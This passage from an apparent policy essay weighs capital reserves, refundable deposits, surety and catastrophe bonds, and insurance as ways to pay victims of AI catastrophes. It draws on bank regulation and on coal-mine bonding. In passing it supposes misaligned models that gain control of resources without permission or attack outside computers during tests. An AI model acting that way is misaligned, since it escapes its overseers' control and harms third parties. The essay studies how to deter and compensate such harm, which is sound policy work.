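Kress lists three ways capital could make a financial system safer. It absorbs losses, it gives shareholders more to lose and so a stronger reason to restrain managers, and it reduces what everyone else pays when a bank fails. The failures of Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and Signature Bank in 2023 cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $34.1 billion. The fund has to recover almost half of that from surviving banks, which Kress says subsidizes risk-taking at the expense of prudent banks. The same criticism applies to making careful AI developers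 pay for a rival's accident.

The evidence that bank capital helps economies recover from crises is stronger than the evidence that it prevents them. *Bank Capital Redux* (2021), by Òscar Jordà and co-authors, studied banks' balance sheets in 17 countries since 1870 and found that countries whose banks had more capital were no less likely to have a banking crisis, but recovered from one faster. Research for the Basel Committee, which Kress cites, also found faster recoveries. When a country's banks entered a crisis with a capital ratio one percentage point higher, its economy grew 0.18 percentage points faster in each of the next five years, which adds up to almost 1% of national income.

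The Bank of England holds that more capital also makes crises less likely. It weighs that benefit against the higher cost of borrowing when it chooses a capital target for British banks. Jordà's finding does not rule out this benefit, because investors and regulators may demand more capital from banks they consider risky. If they do, banking systems with a lot of capital would look no safer than others even though the capital was protecting them.

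This pattern is discouraging for AI. Economies recover faster when banks have capital because those banks can keep lending. An AI developer does not lend, so its capital would help the economy recover only by paying victims or keeping the developer's services running. People who fear an AI catastrophe mainly want to prevent it, and prevention is the effect of capital that bank data support least.

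### Looser rules in 2026

Regulators in several countries are reducing bank capital requirements. In a Congressional Research Service primer updated in July 2026, Scott and Labonte expect American rules proposed or finalized since 2025 to lower required capital overall. In March, three federal agencies withdrew a 2023 plan and issued new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The 2023 plan would have raised common equity requirements by an estimated 16% at the companies it covered.

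On September 30, the Federal Reserve finalized changes to its stress test that should make the resulting capital requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). The board approved the changes 6–1 and will average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the Fed expected to finalize its remaining Basel III rules soon (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

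The Bank of England cut its target for a broad measure of capital from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets in December 2025 and confirmed the cut in July. It also proposes to lower the minimum leverage ratio from 3.25% to 3% and add a 0.25% buffer that it could release in a crisis. Canada lowered a buffer for its largest banks from 3.5% to 3% in June.

Some of these changes may be sensible, since British regulators can cite better risk measurement and ten years of experience. But an AI capital rule would face the same pressure from industry, and regulators would have no comparable record to show how much capital is enough.

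### A reserve based on token revenue

In July 2026, a former investment-bank trader who now researches explainable AI proposed that developers hold a reserve against the risk that their models are misaligned, meaning they act against people's intentions. The reserve would be a percentage of revenue from tokens, the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that developers usually charge by. The percentage would rise with a model's capability and fall if outsiders could verify its behavior.

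| Type of model | Share of token revenue | Reserve on $10 billion of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized, with more than 80% of outputs formally verified | 1% to 3% | $100 million to $300 million |
| General frontier model that has passed outside tests | 5% to 10% | $500 million to $1 billion |
| Highly capable and autonomous, with reasoning nobody can verify | 20% to 35% or more | $2 billion to $3.5 billion or more |

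A developer with several models would add up the amounts. Suppose $1 billion of its revenue comes from specialized models, $4 billion from tested general models and $5 billion from the riskiest kind. At the middle of each range, its reserve would be:

(2% × $1 billion) + (7.5% × $4 billion) + (27.5% × $5 billion) = about $1.7 billion

These sums are large enough to affect a developer's choices. If all $10 billion came from the riskiest kind of model, moving it to the middle category would free about $2 billion. If the developer's investors want a return of 15% a year and the reserve earns 4%, holding that $2 billion in reserve costs them $220 million a year. The developer would therefore gain by spending up to that much a year to make its model verifiable.

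State laws in California and New York count more than $1 billion in damage as catastrophic, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). A developer with $10 billion of revenue would hold at most $1 billion in reserve for a tested general model, which would not fully compensate the victims of damage above that threshold. The reserve would be larger if the percentage set a yearly contribution instead of the reserve's total size. If the developer paid in 20% to 35% of its revenue every year, the reserve would reach $10 billion to $17.5 billion after five years.

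Like an insurance premium based on sales, a reserve based on revenue would not account for dangerous internal tests. It would also not account for some dangers after release. A developer that gives away its model's weights earns no token revenue from people who run their own copies, so it would need no reserve for those copies. If another developer halved its prices and customers used twice as many tokens, its revenue, and therefore its reserve, would stay the same while its model did twice as much work.

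Formal verification has a different problem, because a correct answer can still be dangerous. Software might prove that a model's code does exactly what the user asked for, even if the user asked for a program to hack into a hospital's computers. Verification alone does not show that a model is aligned, so the proposal would combine it with outside attempts to make the model misbehave.

The proposal also says that banks place capital with the central bank, the mistake that Kress corrects. The proposal makes more sense as a plan for a cash reserve than for a capital ratio.

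### Safeguards in place of money

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a framework that borrows the structure of Basel III but requires safeguards instead of capital. It would cover models that developers use internally for research, testing and production. Riskier models would face stricter controls, such as isolation from networks, limits on the tools they can use, slower deployment and more independent audits.

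Three measures would determine how strict the controls are. Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a model runs in a test environment with a reach of 0.1. If the developer then connects the model to most of the company's internal systems, raising its reach to 0.5, the score rises fivefold, although the model itself has not changed. Mehta would set a minimum reach for very capable models, so that a developer could not bring the score to zero by locking the model in a test environment.

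Another measure counts the hours that experts spend trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight given to independent experts and those with fuller access. In Mehta's illustration, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour of ordinary queries. The last measure scores how consistently the model follows its safety rules under pressure.

Mehta expects developers to manipulate these measures, as banks have done with risk weights. Banks that use their own models can underestimate their risk, so the latest Basel standard requires their risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. As an equivalent safeguard for AI developers, Mehta proposes a standard table for scoring autonomy and reach, with outside audits and publication of both the developer's own score and the score from the table.

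Another proposal, a version of the countercyclical buffer, would tighten controls across the industry when capabilities were advancing quickly and relax them when progress slowed. Mehta hopes this would discourage racing and make the rules easier to defend politically.

Mehta's plan would have been more useful than a reserve before the Hugging Face breach, because better isolation might have prevented the breach. However, the plan offers no money to victims. A regulator could combine the two approaches by using effective compute-at-risk to set the size of a developer's reserve, which would then cover internal tests that earn no revenue.

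### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A bank's losses come mostly from its own assets, such as loans. It cannot lose more than $30 billion on $30 billion of business loans, so its balance sheet limits the loss and gives regulators a starting point for estimating it. The worst losses an AI developer could cause would fall on other people, and its balance sheet doesn't limit them, so a company with $5 billion of assets could train a model that does $500 billion of damage.

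When borrowers default, a bank's assets lose value and its capital absorbs the loss automatically. Harm to third parties reduces an AI developer's capital only when the developer accepts that it owes them money or a court orders it to pay. A developer could therefore continue to meet its capital requirement for years after an accident while victims tried to prove their case.

No agreed risk weights exist for AI models. Banks can estimate the risk of a mortgage from decades of defaults, yet they still misjudged mortgage securities before 2008. AI developers usually base their safety rules on what a model can do, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability is only a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. A capital rule needs estimates of both, because a regulator cannot tell from a model's ability to write malicious code whether its developer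 should hold $1 billion or $50 billion.

For misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes breaking each danger into scenarios, estimating the harm that would happen without AI and the harm that AI adds, and linking the result to scores on capability tests. This could eventually produce a rough risk weight. But many developers measure added risk against a baseline that shifts as other models improve. If regulators based capital requirements on such a measure, every developer's requirement could fall as the whole industry became more dangerous.

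Mehta adds that bank regulators have supports that AI regulators would lack. Auditors can check a bank's capital because its accounts must balance, and lenders and investors constantly reassess its risk. A central bank can lend to a sound bank that runs short of cash, but no institution can undo the spread of a misaligned model. Mehta concedes that ratios and buffers might give false assurance without these supports.

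### Ordinary equity or a separate reserve

An accident that gives victims claims against a developer could also destroy much of the capital meant to pay them. This is clearest if a rule measures capital by the market value of the developer's shares, which could collapse within hours. Bank rules use book value, which is steadier, but a disaster would reduce that too.

Suppose a developer has $30 billion of assets and owes $10 billion in loans secured by its chips and other assets, so its capital is $20 billion. After a catastrophe, customers leave and regulators shut down its models. The developer spends its cash on running costs and lawyers before the victims win in court, and buyers pay little for its other assets because the whole industry is in trouble.

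| | In the accounts before the accident | When victims win in court |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $3 billion | None |
| Chips and data centers | $20 billion | $7 billion |
| Shares in other AI companies | $7 billion | $1.75 billion |
| Total assets | $30 billion | $8.75 billion |
| Owed to secured lenders | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Left for victims | $20 billion | Nothing |

The lenders' security gives them first claim, so they take everything and the victims get nothing from the $20 billion of capital. The victims would fare better if the accident affected only one developer and its rivals still wanted the chips, but victims need the money most after a disaster that frightens the whole industry.

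Now suppose the law had required the developer to keep its $3 billion of cash in a segregated reserve, which an independent trustee held in short-term government bonds and lenders could not claim. The victims would receive $3 billion. A small reserve of this kind can do more to compensate victims than a much larger amount of ordinary equity.

The reserve has a weaker effect on how careful the developer is. If the developer fills the reserve with cash it already has, its owners have the same $20 billion to lose as before. They have more at stake only if they put in new money, and that raises the total by just 15%, from $20 billion to $23 billion. A segregated reserve would give a developer with few other assets a stronger incentive to take care.

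A reserve also costs more than a bank-style capital rule because the developer has to set the money aside. With the same 15% and 4% returns as before, a $3 billion reserve would cost the developer's investors $330 million a year. A $3 billion insurance policy would cost $180 million to $300 million at the prices insurers quoted to Trout for catastrophe cover, if any insurer would sell one. But with a reserve, the developer would lose its own money in an accident, which avoids the moral hazard that a flat-priced insurance policy creates.

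The graduated penalties in bank rules would be worth copying. A bank that dips into its capital buffers faces only limits on paying out profits, but regulators take over if its capital falls below the minimum. Limits on dividends would have little effect on a fast-growing developer that pays none. A law could instead bar a developer with a partly depleted reserve from starting new frontier training runs, and make it hand its models to a supervised operator if the reserve ran out. Hospitals and utilities could then keep using models that were still safe to run, while people the developer had harmed collected what was left of its assets.

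## Bonds and deposits posted in advance

A segregated reserve stays in place while a developer operates. A law could instead require the developer to post money before a single activity, such as one training run or one model release, and to get it back if no harm followed. People usually call such money a bond, but arrangements called bonds differ greatly in who pays for an accident.

### Deposits, surety bonds and catastrophe bonds

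With a cash deposit, the developer gives its own money to a trustee before it starts. If a defined event occurs, the trustee pays the money to the victims or the state. Otherwise the developer gets it back.

With a surety bond, the developer pays a yearly premium to a surety, usually an insurance company, that guarantees the developer's obligation. If the surety pays out $500 million, a solvent developer must repay all of it. If the developer is bankrupt and can repay only $100 million, the surety loses the other $400 million. Sureties therefore behave much like lenders, studying a customer's finances and often requiring collateral.

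With a catastrophe bond, investors put up the money, and a separate company holds it. The investors receive yearly payments for taking the risk. If a defined disaster occurs, they lose some or all of their money and cannot recover it from the developer.

| | Cash deposit | Surety bond | Catastrophe bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who puts up the money | The developer, in advance | The surety, after a default | Investors, in advance |
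| What the developer pays meanwhile | The return it could have earned elsewhere | A premium | A yearly payment to investors |
| Who receives the money | Victims or the state | The state, or victims if the law says so | The developer, or victims if the contract says so |
| What triggers payment | The event named in the law | The developer's failure to meet its obligation | The disaster named in the contract |
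| Who bears the final loss | The developer's owners | The developer if it can repay, otherwise the surety | The investors |

A deposit gives the developer the clearest reason to be careful, because the developer stands to lose its own money. A surety bond has the same effect while the developer is solvent, but a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer would leave the surety with the loss. A surety that expected this would demand collateral for nearly the full amount, so the bond would tie up almost as much of the developer's capital as a deposit.

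### Paying for the worst case first

The most ambitious deposit proposal comes from environmental economics. Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, proposed that a firm deposit a sum equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might do. The money would earn interest, and the firm would get it back, with part of the interest, only if it could prove that the damage had not happened or would not happen. If damage occurred, the money would pay for repairs and compensate victims.

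*An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system* (Cornwell and Costanza, 1994) compares an assurance bond to the deposit on a glass bottle. A bottle deposit only has to be large enough to make returning the bottle worthwhile, whereas an assurance bond has to cover the worst case, which the regulator would estimate with advice from independent scientists.

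Bonds could suit AI better than insurance in one respect. Insurers want a record of past losses, whereas *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities* (Perrings, 1989) designs a bond for activities that have no such record. The regulator sets the bond at the worst loss it finds believable, without needing to know how likely a disaster is, and revises the sum as evidence comes in.

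Those revisions give the firm a reason to study the dangers of its product. In Perrings's model the regulator keeps the interest, so a deposit of W costs the firm r × W a year, where r is the rate of return. The firm launches its product only if the expected profit exceeds that cost.

Suppose a regulator demands a $2 billion deposit before a developer releases a model, because the regulator cannot rule out that the model would help someone attack a power grid. If the developer's investors want a 15% annual return, the deposit costs them $300 million a year. The developer expects the model to earn only $200 million a year, so it doesn't release the model. It then spends $30 million on research that convinces the regulator that the worst plausible loss is $500 million. The regulator lowers the deposit to that amount, which reduces the annual cost to $75 million, and the developer releases the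 model.

The developer might pay for whatever research lowers its deposit. Perrings expects firms' own studies to understate the harm, and would use the interest on the deposit to fund public research. At 4%, the $2 billion deposit would earn $80 million a year, enough for a good deal of independent testing, although that income would fall whenever the deposit did.

Cornwell and Costanza tested the incentive with a computer game. Each player ran a simulated company for 60 years and chose how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first, players paid uncertain amounts for damage after it occurred. At a random point between years 20 and 40, the game switched to an assurance bond. In the preliminary results, players earned more profit per unit of waste under the bond. But this is weak evidence, because players always had at least 20 simulated years of practice before the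 bond was introduced.

### What goes wrong with deposits

Economists had already studied a similar arrangement in which employees post money and lose it if caught shirking. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) used that research to identify three problems with environmental bonds: liquidity constraints, moral hazard and legal restrictions.

Assurance bonds can create a liquidity problem, because a firm may be unable to spare the money even for a project worth doing. Trout proposed a $200 million fee, equal to the expected harm, for a training run with a 0.2% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A deposit covering that worst case in full would be $100 billion. Even if the developer received all the interest, at 4%, its investors would forgo $11 billion a year, or 55 times the expected harm. However, the developer would eventually get the deposit back,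 whereas under Trout's proposal the government would keep the fee.

Kysar (2010), in *Ecologic*, considers this refund an advantage when nobody can predict the harm, because a regulator can return an excessive deposit once it knows more, whereas an excessive tax is not refunded. Kysar, who proposed assurance bonds for nanotechnology, suggests that firms could also borrow against their deposits. That would ease the shortage of cash, but the lenders would have to rank behind the victims, or the money could go to the lenders after an accident.

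Moral hazard can affect whoever holds the bond. An employer can falsely accuse a worker of shirking and keep the bond, and a regulator whose budget benefits from forfeited deposits has a similar temptation. Sending forfeited deposits to victims instead would remove most of that temptation. The legal restrictions are probably easiest to overcome if a statute creates the deposit, although a developer could still challenge a forfeiture in court.

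Kysar notes that when harm is slow to appear or hard to trace, sureties may charge more, demand substantial collateral or refuse to issue a bond. He sees some merit in this, because a surety could insist on better research first. He adds that if no surety will offer a bond at a price the industry can bear, this is powerful evidence that the possible harm is large compared with the benefits. That inference is too strong, because a surety may refuse when it cannot estimate the harm, and its decision takes no account of benefits to the public.

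Regulators have more often set bonds too low than too high. The owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado had posted about $5 million when it went bankrupt, and the cleanup cost over $150 million. If a bond is smaller than the cost of complying, a company can also save money by forfeiting it. Indonesia required logging companies to post bonds for replanting but set them at a fraction of what replanting cost, and many companies gave up the money.

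The approach can still be worthwhile even with these failures. Boyd reviewed American rules that require polluters to show they can pay, and found that the rules significantly improve deterrence and cost recovery despite their faults.

### How coal companies guaranteed themselves

American law requires coal companies to restore the land they mine and to guarantee the cost in advance. In 2017 regulators held about $10.2 billion of these guarantees, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018). Some were surety bonds, and others were backed by assets such as certificates of deposit. The rest were "self-bonds", in which a company promised to pay, backed only by its own financial strength. Unlike a captive insurer, a self-bond has no separate assets.

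Between August 2015 and April 2016, the country's three largest coal companies filed for bankruptcy. *Now is the time to end self-bonding* (Cohn, 2018), a report for a network of community groups campaigning against the practice, put the three companies' self-bonds at $2.3 billion. Insurance Journal (2016), using the companies' securities filings, reported about $3.6 billion. The lower figure fits better with the industry-wide total of $3.3 billion in iNFOnews' *Mine environmental risk grows with bankruptcies in big coal*.

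Companies could qualify for self-bonding through a credit rating or by meeting two financial ratios: total liabilities of at most 2.5 times net worth, and short-term assets of at least 1.2 times short-term debts. These ratios relied on the companies' own valuations of their mines. When Peabody Energy came out of bankruptcy, it cut the stated value of its land and coal from $10.3 billion to $3.8 billion.

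Peabody and Arch Coal also used a loophole that let a subsidiary guarantee the cleanup if its own accounts passed the tests, even if the parent company's did not. In February 2015 the federal mining regulator defended this practice as fully legal. Arch and its subsidiary filed for bankruptcy within a year. The subsidiaries had pledged their assets to support their parents' debts, so they were never independently sound.

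Regulators could order a weakening company to replace its self-bonds, often within 90 days. But a surety bond required collateral, which used up cash the company needed to survive. Alpha Natural Resources cited such demands from Wyoming and West Virginia when it filed for bankruptcy. Once in bankruptcy, the companies could threaten to close down and leave the states with the whole cleanup. They kept mining without adequate bonds, and Wyoming settled for promises of about 16 cents on the dollar, according to figures from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy.

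| Company | Total self-bonds | Cleanup liabilities in Wyoming | Sum promised to Wyoming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Natural Resources | $655 million | $411 million | $67 million |
| Arch Coal | $486 million | $486 million | $75 million |
| Peabody Energy | $1.2 billion | $790 million | $127 million |

The states avoided the worst because all three companies reorganized instead of closing, and each agreed to replace its self-bonds as it left bankruptcy. In four western states, self-bonds fell from about $2.6 billion in 2015 to $577 million at the start of 2018, and surety bonds replaced most of them. Surety bonds were fairly cheap. Peabody received lower quotes than its managers expected, and a competitor, Cloud Peak Energy, had to post collateral of only 15% of its bonds' value, later reduced to 5.5%. GAO advised Congress to abolish self-bonding, but Congress had not done so by February 2026.

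Lawmakers would face pressure to make the same exception in a financial responsibility law for AI. The richest developers would pass almost any test of their accounts and could argue that tying up cash was pointless. If a developer's finances later worsened, the regulator would have to demand billions of dollars from a company that was short of money and whose models hospitals and utilities might rely on. Regulators should therefore require real collateral while the developer can easily afford it.

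### A deposit for a training run or a release

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for a refundable deposit on a training run or a model release. The closest is *Quantifying Trust* (2026), which combines escrow, collateral and underwriting for individual jobs done by AI agents. For example, a customer might ask an agent to exchange currency, and a mistake could cost far more than the agent's fee. The plan borrows from construction, where a contractor's performance bond protects the project's owner. The plan mainly protects people who hire an agent, whereas a frontier developer's deposit would have to protect third parties.

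A deposit or license required only at release would come too late for accidents during testing, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) points out that thieves could also steal a model before release. The developer should therefore post the deposit before training begins, and the regulator could adjust the amount once tests show what the model can do.

The law would also have to specify when a developer forfeits the money. Kysar distinguishes bonds that guarantee compliance with a standard from bonds that guarantee payment for harm, and an AI deposit could do both. The developer could forfeit a fixed part if it let a thief copy the model's weights, or if the model attacked outside computers during a test. The rest would pay for proven damage. After the Hugging Face breach, a trustee could have paid the fixed part to Hugging Face without waiting for a negligence lawsuit.

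Automatic forfeiture gives a developer an incentive to hide a breach so that it can keep its deposit. The law could return half of the deposit's fixed part to a developer that reported the breach promptly, and take the whole deposit from one that concealed it.

The regulator is a poor choice to decide whether an event has occurred, because it may have approved the training run and may fear bankrupting an important company. An independent panel with access to the developer's logs could decide quickly whether to freeze the money, and a court could then settle disputed claims.

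Returning the deposit is harder than collecting it, as the following possible rules show.

| What the developer does | When the money could go back |
|---|---|
| Trains a model and never releases it | After it deletes the weights and investigators find no sign of theft |
| Offers the model from its own servers | After it retires the model and the time limit for claims passes |
| Releases the weights | No natural date, because copies remain in use |

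Under Costanza and Perrings's rule, a developer that released its weights would probably never get its deposit back, because it could not prove that no copy would ever cause harm. Holding the deposit for a fixed period would be more practical but still expensive. Under the ARCH Act, victims could still sue almost 11 years after a release. A $1 billion deposit held for 11 years would cost investors about $110 million a year, or $1.2 billion in total, even if the developer kept the interest.

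The regulator could instead reduce the deposit once equally capable models were freely available, since one more copy would add little danger. But deposits would then shrink across the industry as dangerous models spread. Kysar describes a phased alternative from work on carbon storage, in which an industry-funded pool replaces the individual bonds and the public eventually takes over responsibility. Applied to released weights, this would free the developer's money, but later victims would depend on its competitors, and then on taxpayers, for compensation.

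### Catastrophe bonds for AI

If developers do not want to tie up their own money, investors could supply it instead. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggested that large AI incidents might prompt a market in catastrophe bonds. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), by Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil, worked out how such bonds might operate. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk. Weil, a law professor, later proposed compulsory insurance in place of hired auditors.

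A developer would set up a separate company to sell bonds to hedge funds and other large investors. That company would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, some or all of the money would go toward the losses. Otherwise, the investors would get their money back when the bonds expired. Developers might do this voluntarily to protect themselves from lawsuits, or regulators could require a minimum amount as a condition of a license.

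Money raised through an AI catastrophe bond would be safer than a developer's ordinary capital, because it would belong to a separate company that an accident would not ruin. But an ordinary catastrophe bond pays the insurer that sponsored it. If an AI bond similarly paid a bankrupt developer, the developer's lenders might claim the money, so a license condition should require the bond to pay victims directly.

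Reti and Weil estimate the coupon from the expected yearly loss, L, and a multiple, m, that compensates investors for risk:

coupon = L + m × L

They guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a multiple of 4 to 6. Ordinary catastrophe bonds have had multiples of about 2 to 5. The coupon would then be:

2% + (4 × 2%) = 10%

2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%

They next suppose that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year, since leading laboratories already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. This $50 million a year would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. They call this a floor, and think that regulation and growing confidence could expand the market to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

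The first bonds would add little to the cover Trout thinks insurers might already provide, and they would cost more than the 6% to 10% those insurers quoted. If the developers divided the bonds equally, each would have only $70 million to $100 million of cover. The case for catastrophe bonds is that the amount of cover could grow. Investors had a record $136 billion in catastrophe bonds and similar securities in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Surge in Hedge Fund Money Transforms an Old Insurance Market* (2026). But $5 billion of AI bonds would cost the five developers a total of $500 million to $700 million a year, at least ten times what Reti and Weil suppose they would pay at first.

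### Whether the bonds would make developers safer

Once investors have agreed to bear a loss, the developer has less reason to prevent it. Reti and Weil would counter this with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices. Safer developers would pay a lower coupon. The index could draw on evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and developers would have to publish information about their risks and submit to outside audits.

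At the proposed size, the discount would be small. If a developer had $100 million of bonds and a better score cut its coupon from 14% to 10%, it would save $4 million a year, which would not pay for a serious safety program at a company that already spends hundreds of millions. With $1 billion of bonds, it would save $40 million a year, enough to affect some decisions. Until the market grew that much, the audits and disclosure would probably improve safety more than the discount would.

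Reti and Weil compare the index to a credit rating. The index would therefore need protection from the leniency that Weil later criticized in rating agencies. For instance, investors could choose and pay the evaluators.

### Defining the trigger

A bond's contract must state exactly when investors lose their money. Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger. The first is a court award, which is accurate but slow, and investors could not safely get their money back while a case continued. Merck's dispute over the NotPetya attack, for example, took more than six years. The second is a measurable event, such as a model gaining control of resources above some threshold without permission, which could release money much faster. The third is total losses from AI across the industry passing a set sum. This would avoid arguments about which developer was responsible, but a careful developer's investors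 could lose money because of a careless competitor.

A measurable event is the most attractive trigger for victims but the hardest to define in a contract. One reader of the article asked whether a model would count as controlling resources held in the name of a person it was directing. The reader also asked what would happen if models from several developers acted together, or if a person used a weapon that a model had helped to obtain. A contract could miss all these cases and still pay out for a harmless technical breach. Investors would also depend on the developer's own logs to learn whether the event had happened.

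Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers. A technical failure would move the money into escrow, and a court would confirm liability before anyone received it. This would stop investors from withdrawing the money when the bond expired, but victims would still have to wait for the court. A better compromise might pay a small part immediately for urgent needs and hold the rest.

Another reader objected that after the worst catastrophes there might be no courts or industry left. No financial instrument can solve that problem, but the bonds could still be useful for smaller disasters, such as a blackout, if the contract described those disasters well.

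### Finding buyers

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely affects the rest of their portfolio. An AI catastrophe would probably push down AI shares just as the bonds lost their value. Reti and Weil accept that this might reduce demand, but suggest that bondholders could also bet against technology shares. Such a bet loses money whenever those shares rise, so investors would want a higher coupon to compensate.

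They also argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. Investors might equally have stayed away because they did not understand the trigger or disliked the link with AI shares.

Wildfire bonds give some reason for optimism about bonds for AI risk. A few years ago investors considered wildfires too difficult to model, yet in 2025 insurers issued more than $5 billion of bonds with some exposure to them, according to Claims Journal's *Cat Bonds Linked to Wildfires Lose ‘Once Untouchable’ Status* (2025). Total catastrophe bond issuance reached a record $23 billion that year, partly because of wildfires. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because wildfire investors can study past fires and map the houses near a forest.

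Cyberattacks are a closer comparison, but the market for cyber catastrophe bonds is less settled. Insurers had issued none of the standard bonds in 2026 by early September. Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026) quotes a specialist who said investors were still interested and blamed wider conditions in the insurance market. ProgramBusiness' *Insurers Turn to Catastrophe Bonds to Expand Data Center Risk Coverage* (2026) describes insurers' plans for data center bonds. These would cover risks to the buildings and projects, so investors could buy them without judging what harm the models inside might do to other people.

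## How the available sums compare with catastrophic harm

Insurance, shared pools, capital and bonds would each provide a limited sum to compensate victims. Whether that sum would be enough depends on how much damage an AI catastrophe does. None has happened yet, so the best guide to the likely damage is what other disasters have cost.

### Money that exists today

The insurance that developers have bought for themselves is the smallest of these sums. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, but that may be an overstatement. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower, and that everyone who described the policy agreed it fell far short of the possible claims. EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead.

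Companies in other industries can buy much more insurance. Trout found that the largest single policies, for companies such as airlines and nuclear operators, reach the low billions of dollars. A few companies combine several policies, but Trout thinks no company's total exceeds $20 billion.

Insurers' surplus, which is their assets minus what they expect to owe, stands behind these policies. American property and casualty insurers, which cover homes, cars and businesses, had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023. That money already backs a huge number of promises. Trout estimates their total by dividing yearly premiums of about $0.9 trillion by a typical price of 2% to 3% of the limit:

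$0.9 trillion ÷ 3% = $30 trillion

$0.9 trillion ÷ 2% = $45 trillion

Insurers can promise coverage worth 27 to 41 times their surplus because few customers claim their full policy limits in any one year. But spending the whole surplus on an AI catastrophe would leave their other customers unprotected.

Some developers now have far more money than any insurer would promise them. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which examines the company's October filing to sell shares to the public. Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves at the end of June, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Revenue for July to September was $17.0 billion, about 12 times the figure for the same months of 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic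 swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz explains that it did not spend this money. Its shares had become more valuable, so it had to record a higher value for notes that investors could exchange for shares.

| Money | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cover for new AI risks | Up to $300 million, disputed | October 2025 | Financial Times, cited by CSIS |
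| A first set of AI catastrophe bonds, if developers issued them | $350 million to $500 million | January 2026 | Reti and Weil |
| The American nuclear industry's total for one accident | $16.3 billion | July 2025 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Largest insurance total for any one company | Under $20 billion | 2025 | Trout |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September | $33.2 billion | 2026 | Rijo |
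| Anthropic's cash | $131 billion | October 2026 filing | Mowshowitz |
| Net assets of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Hundreds of billions each | Mid-2025 | Trout |
| Surplus of all US property and casualty insurers | About $1.1 trillion | 2023 | Trout |

These sums cannot be added together. The insurers' surplus backs many of the policies in the table, and reactor owners owe their share only after a nuclear accident.

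### What disasters have cost

The $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe in California's and New York's AI laws is low compared with the worst industrial accidents.

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting an oil spill that lasted 87 days. By early 2018 BP put its total cost at about $65 billion. American law had not required the company responsible for such a well to show that it could pay more than $150 million. BP was rich enough to pay the rest. It suspended its dividend, sold tens of billions of dollars of assets and paid $20 billion into a trust in installments.

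TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant, did not have enough money to pay for the damage from the 2011 meltdowns. Japanese law made it liable without limit but required financial security of only ¥120 billion for the site. In 2023 the Japanese government estimated the total cost at ¥23.4 trillion, 195 times the required security. About ¥8 trillion of that was for dismantling the plant, a cost to TEPCO rather than to victims. The rest, for compensation and cleaning up land, was 128 times the security.

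Even the ¥120 billion came from the government, because private insurers had excluded earthquakes and tsunamis. Although TEPCO's liability was unlimited, taxpayers had to provide the compensation money first. Japan set up a public body to lend it to TEPCO, with TEPCO and other nuclear companies to repay it, and the state took control of TEPCO in 2012.

COVID-19 caused even larger losses, which Weil, in AI Frontiers, puts at $16 trillion for the United States alone, using an estimate that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers published in October 2020, before any vaccine was available. He concedes that no private pool of capital could cover that sum. Nearly half of it was lost economic output, and the rest was the value Cutler and Summers placed on deaths, illness and poorer mental health. If a model helped someone start a similar pandemic, courts would probably award much less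 than $16 trillion, because so much of the loss would be purely financial.

| Loss | Estimated cost | Security the law required beforehand | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophe" under California and New York AI laws | Over $1 billion | None | The laws' own threshold |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | $65 billion | At most $150 million | BP, 2018 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | ¥23.4 trillion (about $165 billion) | ¥120 billion (about $0.8 billion) | Japanese government, 2023 |
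| COVID-19 in the United States | $16 trillion | None | Cutler and Summers, 2020 |

Anthropic's cash would have covered the cost of Deepwater Horizon twice and most of the cost of Fukushima, but less than 1% of the cost of COVID-19. The combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers would have covered about 7% of the pandemic's cost.

### Why market value is not money

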